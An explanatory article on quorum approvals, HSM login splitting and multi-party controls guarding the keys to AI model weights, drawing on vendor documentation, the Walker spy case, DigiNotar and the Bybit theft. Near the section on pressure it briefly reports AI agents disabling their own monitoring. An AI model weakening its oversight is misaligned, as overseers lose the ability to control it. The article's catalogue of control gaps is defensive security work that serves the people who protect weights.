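The basic scheme does not detect a false share. If holder 3 gave 10 instead of 9, the two equations would produce the wrong secret, 2. The scheme also exposes the complete secret twice, when someone creates the shares and when someone combines them. An HSM can do both internally, so that no administrator's computer ever holds the complete secret.

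### Login secrets split among cards

Customers choose between passwords and quorum authentication when they buy a Luna HSM. In the quorum version, each role's login secret is on small USB devices called PED keys, which people plug into a handheld reader. A quorum login works like this:

1. When someone sets up a role, the HSM generates its login secret and divides it into as many as 16 parts. The customer chooses k and n.
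2. The reader writes each part to a separate PED key. Each holder can add a PIN.
3. To log in, holders insert their PED keys into the reader one after another.
4. The HSM checks each part. According to Thales' *MofN Secret Sharing (quorum or multi-person access control)*, it rejects a part that belongs to another role or another secret, and also a part that someone has already presented in the same attempt.
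5. Once it has k valid parts, the HSM combines them and opens the role.

The reader sends the parts directly to the HSM, so a keylogger on an administrator's computer can't capture them. But the HSM counts the parts, not the people presenting them, so one person who has collected three different PED keys and knows any PINs they require can satisfy a quorum of three.

Customers can set a different quorum for each role, or none. A company might require three people to log in as the security officer but only a single PED key to log in as the auditor, so one person could still change what the HSM logs.

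Besides the administrator cards for a Security World, Entrust's nShield HSMs can use operator cards, which protect individual application keys such as K. Entrust's *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026) describes the operations behind a login. To load a "logical token", a secret that protects other keys, the HSM reads an encrypted share of it from each card. Once the HSM has read a quorum of shares, it reassembles the token and can load the application key. Each share also carries an authentication code, so the HSM can reject a forged share instead of computing a wrong secret from it.

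One person can sometimes use a key protected by a set of operator cards. Entrust's *Security Worlds* recommends a quorum of one for customers who want to use the same key on several HSMs at once, and notes that some applications accept only that. Customers can also create keys that need no card, which any copy of the right application can use if it runs on a server with an HSM from the same Security World. A company that wants a quorum for K has to choose a card set with k of at least 2 when it creates the key.

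Shares are also hard to revoke. Someone who leaves the company with a card still holds a valid share until the company replaces the whole set.

### Signed approval tokens

AWS CloudHSM, a service that rents HSMs to individual customers, gives each administrator a complete login but requires colleagues to sign a request. Each administrator generates a private key for signing and a matching public key for checking the signatures, and registers the public key with the HSM. An administrator then sets the quorum, which can be from two to eight but no higher than the number of administrators.

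In an older version of the management software, AWS describes the procedure for creating a user as follows:

1. An officer logs in and requests a token for one named service, in this case user management.
2. Officers sign the token with their private keys, on their own computers.
3. The requesting officer collects the signatures and submits them to the HSM.
4. The HSM approves the token if it has enough valid signatures.
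5. The officer carries out one operation, after which the token no longer works.

The requester's own signature counts, so a quorum of two needs only one colleague to sign. The sample token identifies the service and the requesting officer but not the user the officer wants to create, so a signature approves a type of operation rather than the creation of a particular user.

AWS states that officers can still use these tokens after their validity period runs out. The remaining time shown, 506 seconds in AWS's example, is only how long the token is guaranteed to stay on the HSM. The stricter limits are that each token allows a single operation and stops working when the officer logs out or loses the connection.

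Any officer can set the first quorum value, even one who has not registered a key. In the newer software, AWS lets customers set separate quorums for managing users and for changing the quorum values. In AWS's example, one administrator raises the value for quorum changes from one to two without anyone's approval. A company should therefore set both values before it stores anything important in the HSM. Individual keys can have quorums too, according to AWS's *The quorum category in CloudHSM CLI*, and the customer sets each one when generating, importing or unwrapping the key.

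Google Cloud's *Create and manage a Single-tenant Cloud HSM instance* describes separate roles for proposing, approving and executing an operation. Google recommends keeping the approvers' signing keys on physical devices, whereas AWS's example stores them in passphrase-protected files.

A split login secret gives access to a role, and whoever is logged in can then use all of that role's powers. A signed token allows only one operation, so a dishonest administrator can do much less with it. The HSM can also list which officers approved the operation, whereas a reassembled secret is the same no matter whose cards produced it.

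### The odds against an attacker

Suppose an attacker has probability p of compromising any particular approver during a year, independently of the others. The probability of compromising at least k of n is the upper tail of a binomial distribution:

P = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. For three of five approvers and p = 0.05, the terms are:

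- exactly three compromised: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² ≈ 0.001128
- exactly four: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 ≈ 0.000030
- all five: 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003

They add up to about 0.12%. If any one of the five could act alone, the probability would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. A company that lets each of five administrators edit K's policy alone faces that higher probability, and every administrator it adds raises it.

The 0.12% figure is too low if the attacker already controls one administrator who is also an approver. The attacker then needs only two of the other four approvers, and the probability rises to 1.4%.

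A quorum also makes it harder for the company to use its own keys. If each approver is unreachable 10% of the time, again independently, a 3-of-5 quorum fails whenever three or more are unreachable. By the same formula, this happens for 0.86% of requests, or about one in 117. The table compares several choices.

| Quorum | Attacker gets a quorum | Attacker gets a quorum, starting with one approver | Too few approvers reachable |
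|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 100% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 9.8% | 2.8% |
| 2 of 4 | 1.4% | 14.3% | 0.37% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 1.4% | 0.86% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 0.0006% | 41% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 0.04% | 0.09% |

Requiring all five approvers is very secure but would fail two times in five. A 5-of-9 quorum is better than 3-of-5 on every measure in the table, but the company has to find, vet and train nine suitable people. Thales also warns that logins with many PED keys can exceed the reader's time limit.

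Unlike a cardholder's holiday, a broken card may make a share permanently unavailable. Entrust advises against making k equal to n, because one faulty card would then disable the whole set. If that happened to the administrator cards, the company would have to replace the Security World and generate new keys. On Luna, forgetting a PED key's PIN is equivalent to losing the key. Fortanix, another vendor of key services, warns that a customer who neglects its list of approvers can permanently lose administrative control, and recommends removing people from the list before they leave.

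### Why n should be below 2k

Entrust recommends making n less than twice k, as in 3 of 5 or 5 of 9. With that limit, once k people have formed a quorum, fewer than k remain, so they cannot form a second one. In a 2-of-4 scheme, one pair could approve an operation while the other pair independently approved a conflicting one.

When a quorum is any k of n people, any two quorums share at least 2k − n members. With a 3-of-5 quorum, at least one person must have taken part in both and could tell an investigator about each.

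The rule also makes it easier to respond to a suspected theft. A company that finds three of its five cards in their safes knows that nobody else has a quorum. With four cards and a quorum of two, finding two is not enough, since a thief could have the other two.

Quorum authentication does not prevent overlapping quorums from acting one after another. Entrust points out that a 3-of-5 card set can open the same key on three HSMs in turn, because only one card has to stay in each HSM.

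To avoid lockouts, AWS advises customers to have at least two more officers than the quorum requires. With a quorum of two, that means at least four officers, which breaks Entrust's rule. The smallest quorum that satisfies both is 3 of 5.

### When approvers share a weakness

These probabilities assume that compromising one approver does not make it easier to compromise the next. In most companies it does. Let c be the probability that an attacker takes over something that controls all the approvers. The overall probability becomes:

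P = c + (1 − c) · (binomial tail)

If c is 1%, the figure for 3 of 5 rises from 0.12% to 1.1%. Moving to 5 of 9 lowers it only to 1.0%, so the company would gain far more by removing the shared weakness than by adding four approvers.

Company laptops, for example, usually all run the same management software, and whoever administers it can install programs on any of them. If approvers keep their signing keys in files on these laptops, one rogue administrator could copy every file and record every passphrase. Luna's PED keys are less exposed because they don't depend on the laptops, but storing five of them in one unlocked drawer would be no safer.

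Another is the identity provider, the service employees use to log in to everything else. If approving a request takes only a web login, anyone who can reset passwords and second factors can log in as each approver in turn. Giving each approver a separate signing key prevents this, as long as the identity provider's staff cannot replace the keys. AWS CloudHSM uses the same key pair for quorum approval and multi-factor login, so a thief who steals an officer's signing key can sign approvals and needs only the password to log in as that officer.

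If three of the five approvers report to the same manager, that manager may also be able to get a quorum just by asking.

Several approvers may be the same person. AWS's *Register a user's token-sign quorum strategy using CloudHSM CLI* explains that an administrator becomes an approver by registering a public key from their own account. An administrator who set up the HSM alone could create five accounts and register a key for each, and the HSM would count five approvers. Someone else should confirm in person that each key belongs to a different employee.

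To check a quorum, a reviewer can list every person and system that could act through the approvers or pressure them, and count how many approvers each one could control. Every count should be below the number of approvals required. The reviewer should also check combinations, because a help desk that controls two approvers and a manager who controls two others could together meet a 3-of-5 quorum.

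A quorum is harder to compromise when its approvers come from different parts of the company. Securosys, which makes HSMs, lets customers combine groups. In one of its examples, decryption requires one of seven board members and three of six security officers. With independent approvers and p = 0.05, an attacker would have about a 0.07% chance of success. Board members are also less likely to share a manager or an administrator with the security staff. Letting either group approve alone makes an attack easier. If either two of five board members or four of seven security officers can approve, the probability is 2.3%, almost all of it from the board members.

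### John Walker and two-person integrity

During the Cold War, US Navy ships received many of their cipher keys on paper lists and punched cards, which a custodian on each ship looked after. John Walker, a warrant officer who specialised in communications, was short of money in late 1967 when he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and began selling such keys to the Soviet Union. In the early 1970s he was the custodian aboard the supply ship USS Niagara Falls, and he photographed the keys he was supposed to guard.

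Photographing a key list left the original in the safe, so an inventory would show nothing missing. The Soviets could also use the keys to decrypt messages they had recorded earlier, just as someone with a saved data key can decrypt an old copy of a model's weights.

By the time Walker retired from the Navy in 1976, he had recruited Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman with similar access. He later brought in his brother and his son. The Navy's controls did not expose any of them. Walker's former wife reported him to the FBI in November 1984, and agents arrested him in May 1985, more than 17 years after his first sale. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected that summer, said the Soviets had used the keys to read over a million messages. Rear Admiral William Studeman, the director of naval intelligence, told Whitworth's sentencing court that the losses could have been decisive in a war.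 Walker received a life sentence and died in prison in 2014.

After the arrests, the Navy tightened custody of its top-secret keys through a rule called two-person integrity, which combines dual control with split knowledge. Two authorised people must be present whenever anyone handles the keys, and each must be able to see the other and the keys. The keys are kept in a safe with two combination locks, and nobody may know both combinations.

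Under this rule, Walker could not have photographed the keys aboard the Niagara Falls without a colleague who took part or looked away. Approaching a colleague would have been risky, since a loyal sailor would have reported him. He found a willing colleague in Whitworth only after about seven years of spying alone.

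## Which operations a quorum covers

The Navy could apply two-person integrity whenever anyone handled its keys because the keys were in one safe. Administrators can reach a company's HSM or key service in many more ways, and products generally let customers require a quorum for only some operations. A dishonest administrator who can't get a second signature can try an operation that doesn't need one.

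### The coverage condition

A quorum stops a lone administrator only if every path to decryption or audit control includes an operation that needs a second person. A reviewer can test this coverage condition by calculating which permissions each person could reach without anyone else's approval. The condition holds if nobody's set contains "decrypt with K" or any permission that can weaken the audit record. This is stricter than the separation-of-duty rule, which lets one employee decrypt and another change the logging as long as nobody can do both.

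One operation left outside a quorum can cancel out its benefit. Suppose a company requires three of its five administrators to approve any change to K's policy, but any one of them can restore an HSM backup without the others and then use K on the restored device. If an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each administrator, the attacker's chance of success rises from 0.12% to 22.6%, the same as with no quorum.

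Model servers have to decrypt at any hour, so they can't wait for approvers. Instead, a second person should have to approve anyone changing a server's code, taking on its role or copying its credentials, since each of these could let that person make the server decrypt on their behalf. If the key service accepts only attested workloads, changes to the list of accepted code should also need a second person's approval.

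### What AWS CloudHSM covers

AWS CloudHSM lets customers require a quorum for these operations, according to a November 2025 version of AWS's documentation:

| Group | Operations |
|---|---|
| User management | Creating and deleting users, changing passwords and multi-factor settings |
| Quorum settings | Changing the number of approvals required |
| Connections, on one HSM type only | Changing which client certificates the HSMs trust, and whether clients need one |
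| Key management | Wrapping, unwrapping, sharing and unsharing keys, changing their attributes |
| Key use | Signing |

The list does not include ordinary decryption, changing logs, or restoring backups. AWS's May 2026 description of the same groups doesn't mention ordinary decryption either, but customers should check the current list before they design around this gap.

The quorum for user management still prevents an important attack, in which a single administrator changes a key user's password, logs in as that user and decrypts data.

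A quorum on an individual key cannot require more approvals than the key has users, meaning its owner and anyone the owner has shared it with. To require two approvals for exporting K, a company therefore has to share K with a second user. If K allows ordinary decryption, either user can then decrypt alone.

A company could avoid this by setting K's attributes so that K can unwrap keys but not decrypt data, and by requiring a quorum both to unwrap keys and to change those attributes. Approvers would then have to take part whenever a server needed the data key unwrapped. That might be acceptable for a model the company loads twice a year, but hardly for one that serves customers around the clock.

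### Lowering the quorum

An administrator who could reduce the required approvals from three to one would not need accomplices. CloudHSM prevents this by requiring at least as many approvals to change the number as the number currently in force. AWS also states that user management must never require more approvals than quorum changes do. But the example AWS gives initially breaks this rule, so the HSM may not enforce it.

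Google's single-tenant HSM service gives each customer dedicated HSMs. The customer chooses the number of required approvals during setup and cannot change it afterwards. Google Cloud requires at least two approvals and at least three approvers. Existing approvers can add more, and each new one weakens the quorum. If a 2-of-3 quorum grew to 2 of 10, an attacker's chance of success would rise from 0.7% to 8.6%, again assuming a 5% chance of compromising each approver.

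Amazon's patent *Web of trust management in a distributed system* describes a more general protection, in which new quorum rules take effect only if enough operators approve them under the previous rules. If the first rule requires two people, one person alone can never introduce a rule that requires only one, because that change and every change before it need at least two approvals. The protection depends on the first rule, so a company should have witnesses when it sets up an HSM.

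### A quorum at login

A Luna HSM with activation turned on caches the login secret, so applications need only a password once the cardholders have logged in. Thales explains that a restart or power loss erases the cached secret, so the cardholders have to meet again to log in. Auto-activation, a further option, preserves the login through outages of up to two hours.

The cardholders therefore control when K becomes available but don't approve its individual uses. Until the next restart, anyone who has the password and can connect to the HSM as an authorised client can decrypt alone.

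Luna customers can also require authorisation for a particular key, but Thales' *Per-Key Authorization API* states that this authorisation is a password and cannot be a quorum.

Entrust's *Managing card sets and softcards* describes several ways to protect a key on an nShield HSM:

| Protection | What someone needs to load the key | How long the key stays usable |
|---|---|---|
| Module only | No card or passphrase | At any time |
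| Softcard, an encrypted file | One passphrase | Until the application unloads it |
| Standard card set | A quorum of cards | While the last card stays in the reader |
| Persistent card set | A quorum of cards | Until the application disconnects or removes the key, a time limit expires or the HSM loses power |

Entrust's command-line tool creates a card set with a quorum of one unless the customer specifies a higher number. Nobody can change whether a set is persistent after it is created.

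Entrust recommends keys without cards for web servers that have to recover immediately after a restart. Servers that load model weights have a similar requirement, so an engineer could easily choose this option for K and leave the company with no quorum.

Even a standard card set allows unlimited use of its keys while the last card is in the reader. If cardholders log in once every 90 days and the servers load a model once a minute, each login authorises about 130,000 decryptions, and the cardholders cannot tell whether one of them is a theft. Entrust acknowledges that a Security World cannot prevent an authorised user from using a key fraudulently.

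A login quorum is still useful against someone who steals an HSM that is switched off. A company that loads a model only occasionally can get more from the quorum by using a standard card set and removing the last card after each load. If the company can't keep someone near the reader, a short time limit is the next best choice.

### DigiNotar

Keys that stayed active after login made it easier for an intruder to abuse DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, in 2011. Certificate authorities sign the certificates that browsers use to check whether a website is genuine. According to *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security company Fox-IT's report on the break-in, the intruder entered the network on 17 June, reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July and created the first false certificate on 10 July.

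Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates. An attacker used one of them, issued for Google's domain, to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

DigiNotar kept its signing keys in an HSM, and staff activated them with smartcards. The intruder had full administrative rights on the servers but could issue certificates only with an active key. Some keys were always active because the servers used them to sign lists of revoked certificates automatically. Requiring several cards to activate a key would not have protected those keys, because they were already active.

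The investigators had very little evidence of what the intruder had done with the HSM:

- DigiNotar could not provide records of when staff had used the smartcards to activate keys.
- The certificate software stored its logs on the servers that the intruder controlled. Fox-IT found evidence of tampering, including deleted database records.
- The HSM kept its own log for only a short time and lost it whenever someone turned the power off. This had already happened when Fox-IT arrived. The vendor recommended storing the log on a separate server, but DigiNotar had not done so.

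Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that the absence of suspicious log entries did not rule out misuse. They could rule it out only for the keys behind a group of payment certificates. The intruder had also compromised the server for these certificates, but DigiNotar reported that the smartcard had been in a vault throughout.

Fox-IT noted that an offline record of when the cards were present could have helped show that other keys had not been misused. A company protecting model weights can keep such a record on paper beside the safe, so that an intruder cannot edit it over the network.

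DigiNotar first noticed the false certificates on 19 July, after someone restored a broken test that compared issued certificates with the company's administrative records. A similar test for model weights would compare the decryptions in the HSM's log with the model loads in the deployment records. To detect misuse by an administrator, the test needs at least one record that the administrator cannot change.

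### Multi-party approval in the large clouds

AWS's Multi-party approval feature holds a request until enough members of a team agree, but it covers only a fixed list of operations. In May 2026, AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* listed only operations in its backup service and in Payment Cryptography, a service for payment-card keys. It listed none in the ordinary key service or CloudTrail.

AWS's payment service offers a possible model for protecting other keys. AWS (2026) announced in April that customers can require two or more people to approve the import of a root certificate, even if the requester already has permission. Root certificates determine which outside keys the service trusts. The approval requirement also covers removing the approval team, so one person cannot switch off the approvals and then import a certificate.

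For the ordinary key service, a company has to build the second approval itself. It can remove every individual's permission to edit K's policy and give that permission to a deployment program that acts only after two engineers agree. The same program can manage the audit trail. The company then has to apply the coverage condition to the program's administrators, because anyone who can change the approval rules without a second person can get around them.

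Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview* describes a quorum for managing the dedicated HSMs, including disabling, refreshing and deleting them. Creating and using keys do not require a quorum. Google's list of quorum-protected operations also omits changes to a key's access rules and to Data Access log settings. A key administrator could therefore give themselves permission to decrypt without involving the HSM's approvers.

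The quorum does give customers some control over Google. Disabling the HSMs revokes Google's access to them, and this happens automatically if the approvers don't refresh the HSMs within 120 days. Once the HSMs are disabled, the customer can't use the keys either.

On Azure, Microsoft's *Secure your Azure Managed HSM deployment* recommends Privileged Identity Management, a tool that gives people powerful roles only when they need them and can require approval first. A company can use it for the Managed HSM Administrator role and should also use it for the Managed HSM Crypto Officer role, whose holders can also assign permission to decrypt. As with a login quorum, the approval covers the role, not each operation the person then performs.

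| Operation | AWS key service and CloudTrail | Google single-tenant HSM | Azure Managed HSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrypting with K | No built-in quorum | No built-in quorum | No built-in quorum |
| Changing who may decrypt | No built-in quorum | No built-in quorum | Approval to activate the role |
| Changing the audit configuration | No built-in quorum | No built-in quorum | Approval to activate the role, if the company sets this up |
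| Managing or recovering the HSM | AWS's staff, under internal quorum rules | Quorum for management | Quorum for recovery, with an exception described below |

None of the three services offers a quorum for each decryption, which is reasonable for keys that servers use all day. The lack of quorum approval for policy and logging changes is harder to justify, because these changes are rare and a company could usually wait an hour for a second person to approve them.

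### AWS's own operators

AWS uses quorums of its own staff to approve individual commands. It groups the key service's HSMs and their operators into domains. According to AWS, each domain has a list of trusted operators and a rule for every HSM command that specifies who must approve the command, and operators sign commands with a key pair on a hardware token.

The HSMs hold sensitive key material only in volatile memory. AWS says the HSMs erase this material when they leave operation, including after an unexpected shutdown. In an older post, AWS also says that firmware updates require several people and that an independent group within the company reviews the updates.

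If AWS follows this design, no single operator can reconfigure an HSM to release a customer's keys. But the design does not restrict the customer's own administrators. Their requests reach the HSMs through AWS's servers, and the key service applies whatever policy the customer has set. An administrator who adds themselves to that policy does not need approval from the operators' quorum.

### Account recovery

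People forget passwords and lose login devices, so someone must be able to restore their access. Anyone who can restore access alone may be able to impersonate an approver.

AWS closed a gap of this kind in its Multi-party approval feature. Administrators of a customer's identity service could reset approvers' credentials and vote in their place. Since February, AWS (2026) has required approvers to enter a six-digit code sent to their registered email address. The code is valid for ten minutes and allows three attempts. Customers should make sure their identity administrators cannot read the approvers' email or change the registered addresses, or those administrators could get the codes too.

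Azure Cloud HSM, a separate product from Managed HSM, has a more powerful recovery credential. Its partition owner key, which Microsoft compares to root access, can reset the passwords of officers, who manage the accounts of key users. One person with this key might therefore be able to decrypt data by resetting an officer's password, taking over a key user's account and decrypting as that user.

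Customers can stop officers from managing a particular key user, but Microsoft warns that officers can bypass this restriction with older backups. The service's operation log might not help much either, because it omits user details, key names and whether an operation succeeded.

Nobody needs the partition owner key for everyday operation. Microsoft recommends keeping it offline, and a company can put it in a safe that takes two people to open. The company should guard old backups just as carefully.

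### Emergency access

Companies often have an emergency account that bypasses the usual approvals in case too few approvers can be reached. AWS acknowledges that Multi-party approval may not suit operations that cannot wait. But if one person can open the emergency account and use it to decrypt, the coverage condition fails, no matter how good the ordinary quorum is.

A company can give the emergency account fewer powers. Someone responding to an outage may need to restart servers, and someone responding to a theft may need to disable K, but neither needs to decrypt the weights or change the audit trail. For the rare emergency that does require those powers, the company can split the credential between two people. It should also alert people outside the administrators' team whenever anyone uses the account.

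Spare credentials create a similar risk. Google advises customers to register at least one extra approval key in case an approver loses theirs. An approver who can also get the spare key can meet a quorum of two alone. The company should store the spare where no approver can get it alone.

### Backup restoration

An administrator who can restore K to another HSM alone can decrypt there, out of reach of the first one's quorum and log.

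Azure Managed HSM protects its recovery data, called the security domain, with a quorum. Customers create at least three key pairs and choose how many recovery requires. Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* states that this prevents any single person from acting alone.

Microsoft's *Security domain in Managed HSM overview* explains that someone with the Managed HSM Administrator role can download the security domain again under a new set of protecting keys. This lets customers replace lost keys, but the documented procedure does not require approval from the holders of the old ones, so an administrator who created all the new keys would hold a complete quorum. Microsoft also warns that someone with a compromised security domain and access to key backups could set up their own HSM and decrypt data.

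Microsoft recommends setting an alert for every download of the security domain and using Privileged Identity Management for the administrator role. A company protecting model weights should do both and require a second person's approval to activate the role. It should also deny the HSM's administrators access to the storage that holds the backups.

On Luna HSMs, backing up and restoring keys requires two secrets: the login secret of the officer who manages the keys, and one that defines which HSMs can exchange keys. Customers can set a quorum for either secret. If both have a quorum of one, a single person with both PED keys could copy K to another HSM.

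With nShield, holders of administrator cards can get around the quorum on the operator cards. If the company has enabled recovery, they can use those cards to authorise moving a key from one set of operator cards to another. A 3-of-5 operator quorum therefore offers little protection if one administrator card is enough to move K to a new set.

Entrust allows a different quorum for each action that the administrator cards authorise, so a reviewer has to check every quorum. After a card set is replaced, the old cards still work with old copies of the recovery data, and Entrust recommends erasing those cards as soon as the new set exists.

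### Factory resets and firmware updates

A factory reset can lead to decryption only if the same person can also restore K afterwards, so requiring a second person for the restoration is enough to prevent it.

Firmware enforces the quorum, so someone who could install modified firmware might remove the approval requirement or stop the HSM from logging decryptions. HSMs therefore generally accept only vendor-signed firmware, but an administrator might still be able to install an older signed version with a known flaw.

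Requiring a quorum for updates is a sensible precaution. On an nShield HSM, reloading the Security World after a firmware upgrade requires the administrator cards, so a suitable quorum of those cards prevents one person from completing the upgrade alone. On HSMs where the security officer installs updates, such as Luna, the company can require a quorum to log in as security officer.

### Apple's destroyed cards

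A company can also meet the coverage condition by removing the administrator's powers altogether. Apple did this for the HSMs that guard the recovery records for iCloud Keychain, its service for storing and synchronising passwords. These records let users restore their passwords to a new device.

According to Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain*, a user must log in, respond to a text message and enter a security code to recover a keychain. Each HSM in a cluster checks the number of attempts, and a majority must agree before the cluster releases the escrow record. After ten failed attempts, the cluster destroys the record.

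The HSMs' firmware contains these rules, and changing the firmware required administrative access cards. Apple destroyed the cards, using a blender according to CircleID (2016). If anyone now tries to alter the firmware or reach the private key, the cluster deletes that key.

CircleID's article considers what would have happened if, instead of destroying the cards, Apple had put one copy in its chief executive's safe and another in the FBI director's. The authorities could then have demanded those copies. If no copies remain, threats or court orders cannot make an Apple employee use the cards to change the rules. Outsiders still have to trust that Apple destroyed every copy.

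This also prevents Apple from correcting a mistake in the firmware of those HSMs, whether a security flaw or a badly chosen limit, so it would have to move users to new HSMs. If a cluster deletes its private key, the recovery records are lost, but Apple can notify the affected users and let them enrol again. Users who still have a working device keep their passwords.

A company that removed every administrator of K might not recover as easily. If it lost K, it would lose the weights too, unless it kept a second copy encrypted under a different key. The administrators of that key would also have to meet the coverage condition.

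The company would also need a way to replace the HSM before it failed. It could write a single exception into the original rules, allowing an attested program to transfer the data key to a new HSM after several people approve. This would bring back some of the risk that destroying the cards removed, since those people could be compromised or coerced.

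## Compromised, coerced and deceived approvers

An HSM that enforces a quorum counts valid signatures, but a valid signature does not show whether its owner signed freely, understood the request or was at the keyboard. An attacker who controls one administrator and needs a colleague's signature can steal it, coerce the colleague, or trick them into signing.

### Four kinds of pressure

A second approver helps more in some cases than in others. The table distinguishes a colleague who must approve an operation from one who is only notified.

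| Case | If a colleague must approve | If a colleague only gets a notification | Can the same pressure reach both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Blocks the thief, unless the colleague falls for the request | Learns of it, often too late | Only through a shared weakness, such as one identity provider |
| Willing insider | Blocks the insider, unless the colleague joins in or believes a lie | Learns of it, if the insider can't suppress the notification | Sometimes, through money, loyalty or friendship |
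| Threat | Blocks the act, if the attacker can't reach the colleague | Learns of it, but may think it routine | Yes, if the attacker can threaten both |
| Order from a superior or a court | Seldom blocks the act | Learns of it, unless the order demands secrecy | Usually, because one order can cover the whole staff |

Notifying a colleague of a key release is a poor substitute for requiring their approval, because a thief still has the data key after the colleague locks the account.

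A thief using stolen credentials may know little about the victim's work. The approver can often expose the thief by phoning the victim, on a number the approver already had, to ask about the request.

A phone call to confirm a request does not stop a willing insider, who can answer and approve it. Insiders also know which requests look routine and which colleagues approve without reading. Sharp and Schulte each acted alone, so a second signature would have forced them to recruit someone or to lie. Automated agents can hold administrative rights too. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI found agents weakening the systems that monitored them, so a company should not let an agent approve changes to the agent's own oversight.

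People who are threatened into helping an attacker usually want the attack to fail. If the company requires two approvals, they can truthfully say that they cannot act alone. This makes them less useful to the attacker, but only if the attacker knows about the rule and believes it. A company should therefore be open about requiring two people but keep their names private. The rule may still fail if a frightened administrator tells the approver a convincing lie.

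Approvers who are ordered to release the weights may believe that they ought to obey. A manager can tell two subordinates that a release is urgent and authorised, and both may sign in good faith. A court can address its order to the company, which then instructs as many approvers as it needs. If the order is valid, the company may have no lawful way to refuse, and a quorum is not meant to provide one. But the approvers can check that the order is genuine and covers these weights, and make sure a record of the release survives. One of the approvers for such releases should be a lawyer.

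### The Bybit theft

An attacker who can change what approvers see can get their approval without an accomplice among them. On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the largest such theft at the time. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the money was in a wallet that required at least three signatures. Bybit's signers approved transactions through the website of an outside supplier, Safe.

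The attackers started with Safe. According to Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, they deceived one of its developers, took over his workstation and stole the temporary credentials for his AWS session. CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack* dates the start of the break-in to 4 February and reports that these credentials got the attackers past multi-factor authentication. The theft then went as follows:

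1. The attackers altered the code that Safe's website sent to its users' browsers. It behaved normally unless one of Bybit's signers was about to approve a transaction from this wallet.
2. The signers saw what looked like a routine internal transfer. The altered code sent a different transaction to their signing devices.
3. The signers approved it, which handed control of the wallet to the attackers.
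4. The attackers emptied the wallet.

Bybit's investigators, from the security company Sygnia, examined the three signers' computers. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that they found the altered code in Safe's cloud storage and confirmed it from saved browser files. The code disappeared from Safe's site two minutes after the theft. The FBI attributed the attack to the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea.

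The signing devices received the real transaction, but Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers approved it without checking the full details on the devices. They may have been less careless than this suggests. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what a signer could have seen and found that the underlying data was not human-readable. The most important difference from a normal transfer was the operation type, and Bybit had deliberately approved a transaction of that type before.

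### What each approver has to see

A quorum of k is supposed to force an attacker who controls one approver to overcome k − 1 others separately. If the others all read the request on the same web page, as Bybit's signers did, the attacker only has to alter that page, whatever the value of k. The quorum provides its full benefit only if each approver has a display that an attacker would have to compromise separately.

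A separate display does not help if it shows something unreadable or incomplete. Each approver's device should therefore meet four conditions:

- It works out what to display from the exact data it is about to sign, not from a description supplied by the requester.
- It states the effect of the request in words that the approver understands.
- Neither the requester nor anyone who administers the other approvers' devices can install software on it.
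- The signature covers the whole request, and the system that carries it out accepts nothing else.

The Bybit signers' devices received the true data, but the signers could not easily understand it. The sample approval token for AWS CloudHSM, by contrast, does not name the new user, so even a perfect display could not show the approver who would get access.

Key policies can be just as hard to read. An approver might think a new tag on K is routine maintenance, even if it would let a whole group decrypt. A better display would name the people whom the change would newly allow to decrypt. The device would have to calculate everyone's reachable permissions before and after the change, using a copy of the company's access rules that the requester cannot edit.

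A company can make this easier for a signing device by allowing only a few kinds of change, each with a fixed and readable form. Rivas and colleagues recommend this for wallets like Bybit's, since a wallet limited to ordinary transfers would not have accepted the thieves' transaction. They also suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against predefined policies. For model weights, such a service could reject any request that gives a person permission to decrypt with K, no matter how many people have signed it.

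Rivas and colleagues infer from the attackers' code that Safe's server accepted signatures that did not match the transaction stored with them. If so, the server failed to flag a warning sign. Safe has since added a check for this mismatch. A company's approval system should run the same check, on a machine that its key administrators do not control.

### Experiments on the four-eyes principle

A willing insider who cannot deceive an approver has to recruit one. Several economists have tested whether requiring two people to decide together, which they call the "four-eyes principle", reduces bribery.

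*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) describes a bribery game with 192 participants at the University of Munich. A briber could offer an official up to 12 units of money, and the experimenter tripled the amount. The official could reject the offer, or accept it and decide whether to do the briber a favour. The favour cost the official 4 units and earned the briber 16, but cost the public 24. "The public" meant either other participants or a donation to Doctors without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds.

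In half of the sessions, two officials decided jointly. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still disagreed, the honest choice took effect, so either official could veto a corrupt deal.

Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official. With two, they succeeded 47% of the time if each official received the full bribe, and 42% if they split it. If the two officials had each agreed independently 25% of the time, only about 6% of the deals would have succeeded.

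Schikora attributes the higher success rate to pairs being better at working out how to profit from the game. An official who took the bribe and did nothing in return saved 4 units but might get smaller bribes later, and the experiment counted that round as free of corruption. The higher rate may therefore partly reflect pairs being better at keeping a corrupt bargain, rather than more willing to enter one. The results also come from only 28 pairs of officials.

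Communication between approvers seems to matter. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), a student seminar paper from the University of Passau, describes an experiment with 177 people in groups of one firm and two officials. A bribe succeeded only if both officials accepted it. Some pairs of officials could chat for 30 seconds first.

| | Without chat | With chat |
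|---|---|---|
| An individual official accepted | 50% | 52% |
| Both officials accepted | 25% | 41% |

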